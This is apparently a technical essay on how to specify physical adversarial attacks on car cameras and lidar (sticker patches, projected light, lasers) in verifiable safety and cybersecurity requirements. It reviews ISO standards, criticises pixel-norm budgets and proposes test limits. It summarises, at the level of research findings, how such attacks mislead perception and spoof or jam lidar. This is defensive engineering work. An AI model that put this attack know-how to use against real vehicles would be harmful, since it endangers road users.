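# Physical threat parameters for vehicle perception requirements

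## How physical attacks reach a vehicle's sensors

A modern car monitors the road with several kinds of sensor. Cameras capture signs, lane markings and traffic lights. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects around the car, and other software uses the list to warn the driver, brake or steer.

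In a physical attack, someone changes the scene, or the light reaching a sensor, so that the vehicle misperceives. The attacker does not need access to the car's electronics. The best-known case is a few stickers on a stop sign, and researchers have also used projectors, lasers and infrared light. If a carmaker wants to promise that its perception software withstands such attacks, or a regulator wants to require it, a test laboratory must be told how large the sticker may be or how strong the laser. Which quantities matter depends on where the attack acts in the process that runs from the sign to the brakes.

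### From a stop sign to the brakes

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) surveys 77 papers on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras. It divides the path of a physical attack on a camera into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application.

Daylight strikes a stop sign, and some of it reflects towards the car. The more photons reach a spot on the camera's image sensor, the higher the number the camera records there. Shadows, weather and direct sun also change these numbers, even without an attacker.

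The lens focuses light onto the image sensor, an array of thousands or millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements do not distinguish colours, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over them. In the common Bayer pattern, each block of four elements has one red filter, one blue and two green. Automotive cameras often use other mosaics, in which some elements have no colour filter. Many sensors read the image out line by line (a "rolling shutter"), so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments. Many automotive sensors also merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range image to capture scenes with both deep shadow and bright sun.

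An image signal processor then rebuilds full colour from the mosaic, reduces noise, adjusts tones and often scales or crops the picture for the software that follows. Software also uses the prepared image to set the sensor's exposure and gain, so a bright light in one corner of the view can alter how the camera records everything else.

A neural network, the detector, then processes the image. For every object it finds, it outputs a box around the object, a category such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, distinguish this from a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image. The difference matters for testing because fooling a classifier that receives a cropped sign is weaker evidence about a car than fooling a detector that must first find the sign. A tracker then links detections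 from one frame to the next and retains an object for a short time if the detector misses it. The planning software uses the tracked objects to determine whether the car brakes for the sign.

Lidar sends out its own laser pulses, so it needs no daylight. It times the echoes and multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of light to get the distance. It supplies shapes and positions, while the camera supplies colour and printed detail. Some vehicles combine the two sets of data before planning.

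### Where stickers, projectors and lasers enter

A patch is a printed sticker or poster whose pattern the attacker has computed to mislead a perception model. It acts in the first layer by changing the light that leaves the sign, so the picture can be misleading even when the lens, sensor and image processor all work perfectly. It also stays in place, where every passing car encounters it. The drawback for the attacker is lower precision, because the printer shifts the colours of the computed pattern, and shadow, rotation and changing brightness then distort it further.

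A projector casts its pattern onto the sign as light, so the attacker can switch it on for one car and off for the next, or change the image as the scene changes. Light already falling on the sign reduces the pattern's contrast, which Wang, Yao and colleagues call the main practical weakness of optical attacks. An attacker can also aim projected light at the car, where reflections inside the camera lens create flare in the image. This attack enters at the lens, one layer later than a pattern on the sign, and its success depends on the lens.

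A laser aimed at the camera also leaves the sign untouched. A strong beam blinds the camera by saturating its sensor. Because the sensor is read out line by line, rapidly varying light can produce stripes across the image. Some attacks use infrared light, which the sensor detects but people can't see. The effect of all these attacks depends largely on the camera's design, which Kühr and colleagues find poorly covered in the research. Many studies use smartphones or semi-professional cameras, and none of the 42 security papers in the survey examines the colour filter mosaic, although carmakers choose unusual ones. Results from consumer cameras are therefore only a rough guide to how a car's camera would respond.

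A laser aimed at a lidar bypasses the camera chain. The lidar registers incoming light at its own wavelength as an echo, so light from another source can create echoes where there is no object (spoofing) or mask the real ones (jamming). Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, and a requirement that covers only patches and signs would omit them.

### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

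A hiding attack keeps the system from reporting a real sign or object. An appearing attack makes the system report a sign or object that is not there. In a misclassification attack, the system detects the sign but assigns it the wrong category, for example classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong category in advance, and untargeted if any wrong category will do. Targeted attacks are usually harder.

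The three types of attack lead to different accidents. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction, while one that detects a phantom sign may brake hard in moving traffic. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign has much the same effect on braking as missing it. A test report that gives one success rate for all three types therefore provides little information about safety.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture, parameters and training data, and can calculate how each change to the image shifts the output. A black-box attacker knows none of this, though in the survey by Wang and colleagues this attacker can feed the model images and observe its outputs. Kühr and colleagues add a grey-box attacker with partial knowledge.

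Carmakers keep their models secret, so an attacker would most likely try a transfer attack, which means computing the pattern on a publicly available model and using it against the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested this on four car models from leading US brands in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They rebuilt three published sticker attacks, computed each on two public detectors, and drove towards stop signs and 25 mph signs three times for every combination. Of 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked on all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% reported in the original papers.

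Poor reconstruction probably does not explain the gap, because under the original papers' conditions two of the team's rebuilt attacks came within about three percentage points of the published rates and the third did better. The failures are still weak evidence that an attack never works. An attack that works on one approach in ten would fail three times in a row about 73% of the time, and the cars drove at only 5 mph. The two reliable successes may matter more to a safety engineer than the low average, because a buyer owns one particular car.

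### Per frame and per approach

Some of the gap arises because the studies measured success differently. The earlier studies mostly used the success rate per frame, which is the share of camera frames in which the attack works, averaged over a range of distances. In their road tests, Wang, Xie and colleagues used the success rate per approach, which is the share of drives towards the sign in which the attack achieves its effect by the time the car has to react. Their 6.67% and the earlier 51.6% therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

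The two rates differ because some cars keep a sign in memory after they stop detecting it. Tracking usually holds a missed object for at most about three seconds. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still held the sign in memory after 60 seconds and dropped it only on passing its position. The team calls this spatial memorisation.

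Wang and colleagues describe how an attack that works in 50% of the frames of an approach can have a 0% success rate at hiding a sign but a 100% success rate at making a false one appear. The hiding attack can fail because a single brief detection puts the real sign into memory, while the appearing attack needs only one false detection. In their road tests, they judged success by the sign shown on the car's display, not by whether the car braked.

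### What the two standards require

A requirement is verifiable if evidence can settle whether a product meets it. The vehicle cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 (ISO, 2021) similarly defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. "The car shall resist stickers on signs" is not verifiable, because two laboratories could pick different stickers and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. "The car shall report a stop sign on at least 95 of 100 approaches while a patch covers up to a tenth of the sign" (the figures are invented) is much closer to being verifiable, though it does not specify distance, speed or light. Passing such a test would not show that a tenth was the right limit. The standard uses a separate term, validation, for evidence that the goals themselves are adequate and that the vehicle achieves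 them.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles from design to decommissioning. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) describes its central procedure, threat analysis and risk assessment. The manufacturer defines the function under study, lists the assets to protect and describes the damage that compromising them could cause. It then identifies the attack paths that could lead to this damage and rates the feasibility of each from very low to high. Feasibility and impact together determine the risk. From the risks, the manufacturer derives cybersecurity goals and requirements, verifies and validates them, and assembles a cybersecurity case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risks are not unreasonable.

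The standard defines an attack path as a set of deliberate actions, which covers putting a patch on a sign as well as hacking in the usual sense. In both examples that Marques and colleagues take from the standard, however, the attacker uses Bluetooth to get into a headlamp system that dims the beam when its camera detects an oncoming car. An attacker could also keep the headlights on low beam without any network access, by using a lamp that the camera detects as an oncoming car.

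Compliance is legally voluntary, but there is pressure to comply. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) point out in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* that UN Regulation 155 has made cybersecurity part of vehicle type approval in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. All three work for the HORIBA group, which sells testing and consulting services to carmakers.

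ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends two older safety standards to AI components: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but prove inadequate on the road. A manufacturer that applies it derives safety requirements for the AI component, tests against them, monitors the system in operation and builds a project-specific assurance argument. Its stated concern is unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. That list does not include deliberate attack, and the introduction's table of related publications does not include ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 8800 may still cover attacks through robustness testing, which *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists among the measures it recommends. According to the same paper, ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for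 autonomous products, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities.

Neither ISO document appears to set a numerical limit on a physical attacker. The feasibility grades in ISO/SAE 21434 are based on effort. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), an attack path that takes little effort is rated high and one that takes very high effort is rated very low. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assessed companies against the standard, observe that it gives recommendations for the rating without specifying exactly how to determine it. ISO's final draft (2021) puts the rating guidelines, including the scoring tables, in an annex marked "informative", so they are not binding.

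ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed requirements for processes or products because AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too fast (ISO, 2024, introduction). One clause covers metrics and threshold design, but the manufacturer has to supply the starting figures. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into measurable targets for the AI component. This assumption fails, according to the framework, for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under set conditions and hand control back to a person on request.

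Anyone who rates a sticker or laser attack under ISO/SAE 21434 therefore has to supply the physical quantities. When Kühr and colleagues rated 35 published attacks, they took the standard's "window of opportunity" to mean the distance between the attacker's equipment and the car, and sorted the physical attacks into bands from under 10 centimetres to under 100 metres. Another team could just as reasonably have taken the phrase to mean how many minutes an attacker can spend beside the road.

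## Why pixel-norm budgets do not describe a physical attacker

Research on image classifiers already uses the kind of numerical limit that the two ISO documents lack. The limit, usually 8/255, caps how far an attacker may change an image's pixel values. A carmaker could copy that figure into a requirement, and a laboratory could use existing software to test for it. But the requirement would describe an attacker who edits the image file, and a person with a sticker cannot do that.

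### Three ways to measure a change to an image

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 12,288 numbers. Researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1. If x is the original list and x′ the attacked one, the change is δ = x′ − x. A norm condenses δ into a single number for its size. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists the three that the field uses:

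$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of entries with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. L0 counts the changed entries and ignores the size of each change. For images, people usually count whole pixels. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same.)

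A pixel-norm budget requires that the chosen norm of δ not exceed a limit ε. All the images within that distance of x form the norm ball around x. Researchers test a model by searching this ball for an image that the model gets wrong. The common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the model's error and moves it back into the ball whenever it falls outside. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. A weak search can miss errors, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high.

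An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the use of L-infinity a "reasonable but arbitrary choice" and traces it to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who reasoned that digital devices cannot register changes smaller than their rounding step. That reasoning would justify a limit of about half a level, so a budget of eight levels needs another justification. In practice the figure is a convention. *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design* (Shua, David and Sharif, 2024) applies it to traffic signs on the grounds that it is common.

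### One sticker, many norms

*Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives separate formulas for digital and physical attacks. The digital attacker adds a perturbation δ to the finished image and can change every pixel, while the physical attacker controls only the part of the image that the sticker covers. Even the second formula overstates the physical attacker's control, because the attacker chooses the ink and paper, but light, distance and the camera then determine the resulting δ.

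Suppose a crop from a camera image shows only the face of a sign, at 64 by 64 pixels. A sticker covers 10% of the sign and changes every colour value it covers by 0.8. It covers about 410 pixels, or 1,229 colour values, so the change has an L-infinity norm of 0.8 and an L2 norm of 0.8 × √1,229, or about 28. If the car is twice as far away, the sign fills only 32 by 32 pixels, and the same sticker covers about 102 pixels, or 307 colour values. The L2 norm is then 0.8 × √307, or about 14.

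Lighting has a similar effect. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of patch attacks on photographs of real road signs, models lighting by multiplying every pixel value by a contrast factor and adding a brightness term. Subtracting the picture without the sticker from the picture with it cancels the brightness term, so the change caused by the sticker shrinks in proportion to the contrast. The last column below shows the effect of halving the contrast with the car at its original position.

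| Measure of the same sticker | Sign at 64 × 64 pixels | Sign at 32 × 32 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels, half the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| L2 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| L0 (pixels) | 410 | 102 | 410 |
| Area fraction | 10% | 10% | 10% |

This sticker would exceed an L2 budget of 20 when the car is near and fall within it when the car is far away, even though the sign has not changed. Halving the camera's resolution would have the same effect as doubling the distance.

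L-infinity has a different problem. The sticker's change of 0.8 is 25 times the usual budget, so it lies far outside the ball that a standard test searches. Raising the budget to 0.8 does not help, because at 0.5 the attacker can already turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can pass that test. Training fails at much smaller budgets. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained sign classifiers against L-infinity changes of increasing size. At 32/255, less than a sixth of the sticker's 0.8, the models misread more than 90% of unaltered stop signs.

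Two methods reduce the effect of distance on the L2 size. The first is to rescale every sign crop to a fixed size, as many classifiers do, which removes most of the effect. However, a car's detector has to find the sign in the whole frame, where a distant sign still fills fewer pixels. The second is to divide the L2 size by the square root of the number of values in the crop, which gives the sticker a score of 0.25 at both distances. But this score is just the colour change multiplied by the square root of the area fraction (0.8 × √0.1), so a sticker with four times the area and half the contrast gets the same score. A tester would do better to set the area and the colours separately.

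These norms are also hard to measure at the roadside. They compare the picture with the sticker to the one the camera would have taken at the same moment without it, which does not exist. Two photographs, one before and one after someone applies the sticker, are a poor substitute. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in any of these norms. Simulating the missing picture introduces errors too. Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and tried eight ways of computing how the patch should look under the light in the scene. The best had a root mean square error of 0.11, apparently on the 0 to 1 scale, which is over three times 8/255.

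Anyone can measure a sticker with a ruler. Hingun and colleagues specify their patches in inches, which they consider more useful than pixels for estimating the threat. They had to assume a standard size for each type of sign, because American stop signs come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches and the photographs do not show the size of each sign. A test laboratory that buys its own sign knows its size.

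### What pixel norms are good for

Defenders of pixel norms rarely claim that these norms describe a physical attacker. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) calls them "convenient to implement and to study mathematically". He uses them to extend labels from one image to nearby ones: if x shows a stop sign, every image close enough to x should count as one too, without anyone labelling it by hand. Some norms are poorly suited to this. In his example with handwritten digits, a digit is closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself under L0, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L2, which is one reason he favours L-infinity.

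Hingun and colleagues give evidence that pixel-norm budgets do not track physical threats, so convenience is not a good enough reason to use them. They report that norm-limited attacks succeed on nearly 100% of images, while existing patch attacks failed on most images in their benchmark of 14,651 signs. The norm test overstates the danger from stickers here but understates the danger in the training experiments described below, so a safety margin cannot correct for both errors.

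Pixel norms suit sensor noise, which involves no attacker. Noise disturbs every pixel a little and leaves no mark on the sign, so a limit on the typical or largest disturbance describes it well, and a carmaker has good reason to test for it. Norms suit an intruder who has broken into the car's software and can edit the camera images less well. People do not normally inspect the frames before they reach the detector, so the intruder has no obvious reason to stop at eight levels per pixel.

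Formal proofs are a better argument for norm budgets. A verification program tries to prove that no image in a given set fools the model, and norm balls are sets it can work with. A physical test cannot offer this assurance because it only samples the possible attacks. So far the advantage is partly theoretical. Shua and colleagues ran a leading verifier on images for which every attack tried within the 8/255 budget had failed. On one network, it could not prove any of the images safe in ten minutes each, and it found no counterexamples. On the other, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

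The L0 measure comes closest to describing a sticker, which changes few pixels but may change them by any amount. If the limit is a share of the sign's pixels, it no longer depends on distance. It still lets the attacker scatter the changed pixels, whereas a sticker is one connected piece. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the attacker to a rectangle of fixed size, with any content and at any position in the image. They compare this to an L0 attack with a contiguity constraint and admit that it remains abstract, since real attackers cannot always put the rectangle wherever they like. Further corrections would confine the rectangle to the sign, restrict it to printable colours and require one pattern to work for the vehicle's whole approach. Together, these corrections would replace the L0 budget with a description of a patch by its area, position and print. A projector, which can alter most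 of the sign's pixels at once, would need a different description.

### Whether robustness carries over

A requirement might still use pixel norms if models that withstand norm-bounded attacks also withstood stickers. Shua and colleagues seem at first to have tested this. They redesigned traffic-sign pictograms and their colours to make classifiers harder to fool, and measured the results under a digital and a physical threat model. The digital attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255. The physical attacker could place four square stickers of any colours, covering about 5% of the image.

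For one common type of network, the redesign raised robust accuracy from 49% to 74% against the digital attacker and from 68% to 84% against the physical one. These figures come from separate models, because the team trained one set of classifiers against small changes to every pixel and another against stickers, with different sign designs for each. It never attacked the first classifiers with stickers, so the study does not measure whether robustness to pixel changes carries over to stickers. Shua and colleagues write that they know of no defence that protects one model against both attackers, and leave the problem to future work. Their signs covered seven classes in synthetic images, and they simulated the stickers.

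Wu and colleagues trained one small classifier on American traffic signs in the ordinary way and a second against L-infinity changes that grew in stages to 16/255. They then attacked both with changes of up to 8/255 on all types of sign and with simulated stickers on 40 stop signs.

| Share of signs classified correctly | Ordinary training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered signs | 98.7% | 97.0% |
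| Every pixel changed by up to 8/255 | 24.7% | 86.8% |
| Stickers on 40 stop signs | 25% | 42.5% |
| One patch over 10% of the image | 58.6% | 70.2% |

L-infinity training added 62 percentage points of accuracy against the attack it was meant for, but 17.5 points, or seven of 40 signs, against the stickers. A third classifier, which the team trained against the rectangles described above, classified 90.5% of the stickered stop signs correctly. A classifier can therefore learn to handle most stickered signs, and most of the shortfall comes from training for the wrong attacker. Wu and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

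Some robustness carries over, but unreliably. When a single patch covered 5% of the image, the L-infinity classifier got 87% of signs right, compared with 76% for the ordinary one, and was not far behind the classifier trained on rectangles. In the same team's experiments on faces, L-infinity training reduced accuracy under a patch of that size from 81% to 48%. A car could therefore meet a requirement based on 8/255 and still be easily fooled by stickers, and the requirement would not measure how easily.

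These experiments were simulations, and the sign images were 32 by 32 pixels. Wu and colleagues regard their simulated attacker as somewhat stronger than a real one, whose stickers must work from many viewpoints. Real stickers would probably have done less damage to all three classifiers, but that would not make L-infinity training a good substitute for training against stickers.

### Rules for a realistic attacker

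Gilmer and colleagues made the general case against using pixel norms to measure security. They reviewed the research on defending classifiers against small changes and found that well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a random image from the usual data and may change it within a norm budget. Many of these papers presented their defences as contributions to security, so Gilmer and colleagues asked who this attacker was meant to represent.

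Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by how much freedom they have. Some must preserve the content of a given image, like a pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter, whose viewers will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can watch the fight. Others may submit anything that looks unsuspicious to a person, or, like spammers, anything that still delivers their message. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone may show its camera anything. The most constrained attacker must make a change that is indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that faced this kind of attacker and found no compelling example, yet this is the attacker that the norm budget most resembles.

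Gilmer and colleagues find that the stop sign, the literature's favourite example, fits pixel-norm budgets badly. An attacker at a junction can use stickers, scratches or paint and has no need to hide individual pixel changes. The published stop-sign stickers were "far from subtle". Knocking the sign over is simpler and works better, since it succeeds every time, in any light and from any angle, and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

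This last argument is a strong reason to reject norm budgets but a weaker reason not to test stickers at all. Knocking over a sign can hide it, but cannot make a car read a higher speed limit or see a sign where there is none. Someone is also likely to report a fallen stop sign, while a sticker may stay up for months. The argument does support a test programme that includes crude attacks, such as a bag over the sign, alongside the computed patterns that researchers prefer.

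Gilmer and colleagues also warn that a defence that increases errors on ordinary images helps an attacker who changes nothing and waits for a mistake. This applies to physical defences too. The rectangle-trained classifier that did well against stickers read 92.5% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 98.7% for the ordinary classifier. A requirement to resist stickers should therefore also set a minimum accuracy on clean signs.

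Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed on this point, and the paper includes his view. He holds that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He would weigh accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are present. In one example from his own work, one defended model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Few stop signs carry an adversarial sticker, so by this reasoning a carmaker should give up very little accuracy on clean images for robustness, unless errors under attack are much more dangerous than ordinary errors.

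The recommendation was that researchers start from a real system, state what its attackers can do and only then choose a measure. Later work has accepted part of the criticism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the norm ball as a threat model and not a complete theory of perceptual similarity, and treats the choice of norm and radius as modelling assumptions. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) illustrates the objection more precisely with a photograph of a rose hip. Several changes to the photograph have exactly the same L-infinity size, but some leave a recognisable rose hip and others turn it into something else. A budget large enough to include all these changes forces a perfectly stable classifier to be wrong about the second group, while a smaller budget excludes the harmless changes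 in the first. The paper proposes a better measure, but it also applies to the change in the image, so it would not help a tester at the roadside.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), on models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements, still limits its attacker by L-infinity and calls this "the field-standard threat model and a conservative safety baseline". The baseline would be conservative for stickers if the norm ball contained them, but it does not, even at 25 times the usual radius. The paper's main theorem does not depend on the norm, however. With a proviso, it also holds for any fixed procedure that alters the image, such as adding a simulated sticker of a given size and position.

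## What a physical limit must specify

The norm and ε of a pixel-norm budget determine exactly which images belong to the test, and any replacement has to be as precise. If the limit is "stickers covering up to a tenth of the sign", two laboratories could still disagree about where the sticker may sit, how hard they must search for a pattern that works, and when the car has failed.

### The parts of a limit

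Turning that phrase into a test requires six entries. The table gives them for a patch and a projector, using invented figures.

| Part of the limit | Patch | Projector |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Area fraction, in per cent | Illuminance, in lux |
| Where the tester measures it | On the sign face | On the sign face, minus the ambient light |
| Range | 0 to 10% | 0 to 500 lux |
| Tolerance at the top of the range | 10.0 to 10.5% | 500 to 550 lux |
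| Search for the worst attack | 20 patterns computed on the car's own detector | 20 images computed on the car's own detector |
| Outcome that counts as failure | Car has not reported the sign by 40 m | Car has not reported the sign by 40 m |

Where a limit is measured matters most for light. A projector that puts 500 lux on a sign from 5 metres puts about 125 lux on it from 10 metres, because the same light spreads over four times the area. A limit can apply to the projector's output, which describes the equipment an attacker has to buy and carry, or to the light reaching the sign, which describes the conditions the car has to handle, whatever equipment produced them. For a laser pointed at the camera, the light is measured at the front of the lens instead of at the sign. Limits at the sign or the lens make better tests because any laboratory can reproduce them with its own equipment, but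 someone must then work out what equipment could deliver that much light from the roadside.

A tester who tries only the top of a range needs a reason to ignore the rest. For area, the reason is that an attacker who may cover 10% of the sign can print a 5% pattern and fill the rest of the patch with the sign's own colours, so the larger patch should be at least as dangerous. This argument is weaker at night, because ordinary print does not reflect headlights as a road sign does. For distance, angle and wavelength, neither end of the range is necessarily the most dangerous. For example, a pattern may work at 20 metres and fail at both 10 and 40.

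Some tolerances are easy to meet. The face of a stop sign 762 mm across has an area of 0.48 square metres, so a square patch covering 10% of it has 219 mm sides, and a cutting error of 2 mm changes the area fraction by less than 0.2 percentage points. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports that satellite positioning combined with inertial sensors locates the car to within a centimetre on a test track. Daylight is harder to control because a passing cloud can halve it during a single run. The tolerances in the table allow only upward errors, since a laboratory that used a 9.8% patch would be testing the car below its limit.

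The search for attack patterns is easy to leave out of a limit, but without it, tests that meet the same limit can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose one laboratory prints a single pattern from an old paper and another computes a hundred on the car's own detector. Even if both use 10% patches, the car is much more likely to pass the first laboratory's test. The requirement should therefore state the number of patterns or the amount of computing time, and whether the tester works white-box or with transfer attacks. A fixed set of patterns would make results comparable, but carmakers could tune their software to it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues raise the same concern about the standard dummies in today's tests, which a system may recognise while missing pedestrians in different clothes. Testing each car with both a published set and new patterns would allow comparison and guard against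 such tuning.

A physical limit must also specify which part of the system fails and where on the road the failure occurs. The detector may miss the sign in one frame, the tracker may drop it, or the car may not brake. Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory, so a count of missed frames may be a poor predictor of whether the car stops.

### Who chooses each value

The attacker chooses the size, place and pattern of a patch, so these are threat parameters. The weather, the time of day and the speed of the car are test conditions. The manufacturer chooses the camera, its mounting height, the headlights and the detector, so these are properties of the vehicle. The tester therefore searches for the worst value of each threat parameter, covers the whole range of each test condition, and leaves the vehicle as it is.

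Distance needs careful sorting because the word can refer to a quantity the attacker controls or one the attacker does not. In a patch attack, the distance between the car and the sign changes as the car drives, and the attacker does not control it. When the attacker uses a projector, they choose its distance from the sign. A requirement that limits "distance" is therefore ambiguous unless it names both endpoints.

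A shadow can also be a threat parameter or a test condition. Trees cast shadows on signs, and a person can cast one by holding up a piece of card. The tester measures both by comparing the illuminance inside and outside the shaded area. A sample of ordinary shadows is a fair test for those cast by trees, but a person with a card can keep trying shapes until one misleads a detector. A workable rule is that if someone could choose a value to suit an attack, the tester has to search for the worst one.

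Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) expects traffic sign recognition to work in bad weather and with soiled or damaged signs and cameras, and discusses these conditions under random changes to the input. Dirt usually does land at random, but someone who smears mud on chosen parts of a sign has made a patch, so the limits on patch area and placement should apply. Random soiling and deliberate patches need separate tests, because a detector might read a sign with random mud over half its face but misread one with a computed pattern over a tenth of it.

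Light from a street lamp is a test condition, even if the attacker chooses a sign under the lamp. A light meter on the sign measures the lamp and the attacker's projector together, so the tester takes one reading with the projector off and another with it on. The difference counts towards the attacker's limit. At night the car's headlights also light the sign, and their light is a property of the vehicle.

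Attackers cannot control daylight, but they can put up a patch that works only at dusk and leave it there all day with no extra effort.

### For every attack and every condition

For this reason a requirement has to hold in each condition separately. Its general form is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid a, c) \le p \quad \text{for every } a \in E \text{ and every } c \in D$$

Here *a* is one attack, such as a patch with a given size, position and pattern, and *E* is the threat envelope. The symbol *c* is one set of conditions, *D* is the operational design domain, and *p* is the highest failure rate the requirement allows. Failure has a probability because image noise and the car's exact path in its lane can vary between runs even when the tester changes nothing.

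A limit on the average failure rate would be much weaker. Suppose a patch hides the sign on half of all approaches at dusk and on none at other times, and dusk accounts for 4% of driving. The average failure rate is 2%, so the car would meet a 5% limit on the average even though it misses the sign half the time at dusk. Averaging over attacks causes the same problem. If one pattern in twenty always works and the others never do, the average is 5%, but an attacker who finds that pattern will use only that one.

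The envelope can include the case of no attack, so the formula also covers clean signs. A carmaker would probably want a lower *p* for those.

Tests can only sample a requirement this broad, but one repeatable failure shows that a car does not meet it. Vehicle regulators already use such requirements. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that older regulations describe a test with a few conditions and set pass criteria only for those. Newer ones, such as the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated driving systems, set requirements across a range of operating conditions without limiting the possible test cases, and authorities can retest production vehicles against them. A limit on physical attackers fits the newer pattern, in which the manufacturer must meet the requirement across the whole range without knowing which conditions a laboratory will test.

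In an assumed example, a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stop sign 762 mm across. Its camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees and takes 30 frames a second. The car moves 13.9 metres a second, or 46 cm between frames, so the camera takes about 173 frames over the last 80 metres. At 80 metres the sign is 16 or 17 pixels wide, depending on the lens. The sign and the speed are test conditions and the camera figures are properties of the vehicle, so none of these figures limits the attacker.

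### Combinations nobody could achieve

Suppose the envelope allows up to 500 lux on the sign and a projector up to 50 metres away. Each limit is realistic alone, since a projector 5 metres away may well reach 500 lux and anyone can set one up at 50 metres. But a projector that gives 500 lux at 5 metres gives only 5 lux at 50, so reaching both limits at once would take a hundred times the output, or less with a narrower-beam lens. A car could therefore fail the test because of an attack that nobody can mount. If the carmaker then negotiates the limit down to 5 lux, the test no longer covers the realistic attack from 5 metres.

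The remedy is to limit the quantities jointly. In this example, the illuminance at distance *d* metres may not exceed 500 × (5/*d*)² lux, which in effect limits the projector's output. A joint limit for lasers must also include exposure time. Three seconds of exposure, a distance of 100 metres and a car speed of 50 km/h are each reasonable, but together they require someone to keep a beam on a small lens while the car moves 42 metres.

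Even with joint limits, testers still need to try combinations inside the envelope. A tester who tries five areas, six distances, five angles and four light levels has 5 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 600 test cells, each needing repeated trials. At ten minutes a cell, one pass takes 100 hours. Testing three patch positions as well would raise the total to 1,800 cells. Varying one quantity at a time from a fixed starting point takes only 17 of the original 600 cells, but it would miss a patch that works only when seen from the side in poor light.

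Two shortcuts are easier to defend. If the largest patch is at least as dangerous as the smaller ones, the tester can use only the largest of the five areas, which leaves 120 cells. A few runs with smaller patches would check this assumption. If the tester counts failures per approach, one run with a moving car covers all six distances, which reduces the 120 cells to 20 kinds of approach.

### What published proposals ask for

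The most precise published requirements do not account for an attacker. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British Standards Institution, applies the standard to stop signs as a worked example. Hawkins starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and uses assumptions about speed and braking to derive a requirement that the detector find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

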